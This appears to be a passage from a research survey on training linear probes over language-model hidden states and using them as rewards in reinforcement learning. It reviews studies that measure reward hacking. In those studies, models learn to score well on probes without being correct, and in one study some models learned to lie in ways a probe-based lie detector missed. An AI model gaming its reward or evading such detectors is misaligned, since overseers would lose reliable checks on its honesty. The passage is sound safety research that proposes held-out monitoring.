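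Wen, Ankner and colleagues illustrate the limit in *Unsupervised Elicitation*. On common misconceptions and on checking GSM8K solutions, the models they trained without human labels did about as well as models trained with them. Their method searches for labels that are consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. To show where it fails, they invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poetry favored such poems.

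A probe trained on labels would probably succeed at this task, because the hidden states surely record whether a poem contains the word "sun". But its success would not be evidence that the model considers such poems better. Verified labels carry the same risk, because a probe can combine properties the model represents into a prediction the model never makes. Using a linear probe reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

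### Probes as training rewards

A probe that predicts correctness could supply rewards for reinforcement learning on questions whose answers can't be checked mechanically, and it would need little compute. But the model might learn to get high scores from the probe without being right.

This can happen even if the model isn't deceptive. Suppose it writes 1,000 answers to hard questions, of which 10 are right, and a probe gives high scores to 90% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Then 9 right answers and about 50 wrong ones get high scores, so only about 15% of the rewarded answers are right. Training on them mostly reinforces mistakes the probe misses. Piotrowski and colleagues saw a mild form of this when picking the highest-scoring of many solutions became less accurate than a majority vote.

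The largest experiment described here is Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), which trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to correct false claims in its own long answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, first labelled a set of claims and attempts to correct them. Probes then learned to predict these labels from Gemma's hidden states. During training, one probe scored attempts to withdraw a claim and another scored attempts to replace it. Scoring with probes cost about $3,800 in computing over 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini throughout.

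The complete system trained the model on the probes' scores, and also used probes to find suspicious claims while the model was writing and to choose the best of 32 attempted corrections. It made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. The trained model alone made about 10% fewer. Inserting the corrections into the text made the rest of each answer more accurate, which added 35 percentage points to the reduction, and the corrections themselves added 13. With the same monitoring, the untrained model made roughly 31% fewer false claims, so training accounts for perhaps half of the total reduction.

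Prasad and colleagues checked for several ways the model might have gamed the reward. It made almost as many factual claims per answer as before training (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not become vaguer. The reward probes read the hidden states of the original model, whose weights stayed fixed, as it processed the new text, so the trained model could not raise its score by changing its own hidden states. After training, the probes chose corrections about equally well from the trained model's hidden states, so training had not removed the signal. The test covered one training run, and the researchers think longer training could still teach a model to evade the probes. Gemini also did the final grading, so errors it makes consistently would go unnoticed.

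Freezing the model that the probe reads does not rule out evasion, because a model can still learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studied a setting in which raters prefer a lie unless a probe-based detector flags it. The detector read the original model's hidden states, yet some trained models learned to lie in ways it missed, while others became honest. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught most lies, when the training method left less room to explore new responses, and when a penalty kept the model close to an honest starting point.

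A probe used as a reward passes any fault in its labels on to the model being trained. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict whether an answer to a science question meets a given criterion. Using the probe as a reward raised another model's average score from 0.232 to 0.643. The written verdicts of an 8-billion-parameter judge, when used as the reward instead, raised it to 0.594 and took about 10 times as long to compute. But the probe's labels came from GPT-4o, so training rewarded answers GPT-4o would approve, which for truth elicitation has the same flaw as rewarding answers that humans approve.

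In the same study, the probe on the small model's hidden states had an F1 score, averaged over met and unmet criteria, of 0.835, compared with 0.449 for the model's probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Xie and colleagues tuned the probe's cutoff on separate data but left the cutoff for the probabilities at its default. Villuri and colleagues found for logic problems that changing only the cutoff for the probabilities can close much of such a gap between a probe and a model's outputs.

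Other projects use probes in ways that limit the harm from probe errors. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) rewards a model for writing useful training tasks, using probes that read hidden states from a frozen model. It gives no reward for invalid tasks, and it also tries using the lowest score from several probes, so that a task can't score well by exploiting an error in just one. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), a linear probe only estimates how much reward the model can expect. Training compares the actual reward with this estimate to see whether an attempt went better than usual. The probe takes little enough compute to refit as the model changes, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the true values for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

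*Right Makes Might* (2026) rewards a model when the hidden states of its verified correct solutions resemble one another. This might make correctness easier to read from those states, but it deliberately changes them, so a probe trained beforehand might no longer work.

The best safeguard that verified labels offer is a way to keep checking the probe during training. Researchers could set aside problems that are never used for the reward and measure how well the probe ranks right answers above wrong ones on each problem. A falling score would show that the reward had stopped tracking correctness. A steady score would be weaker evidence that the reward still tracked it, because a model could remain honest on problems where a program checks its answers and learn to exploit the probe on questions without such a check.
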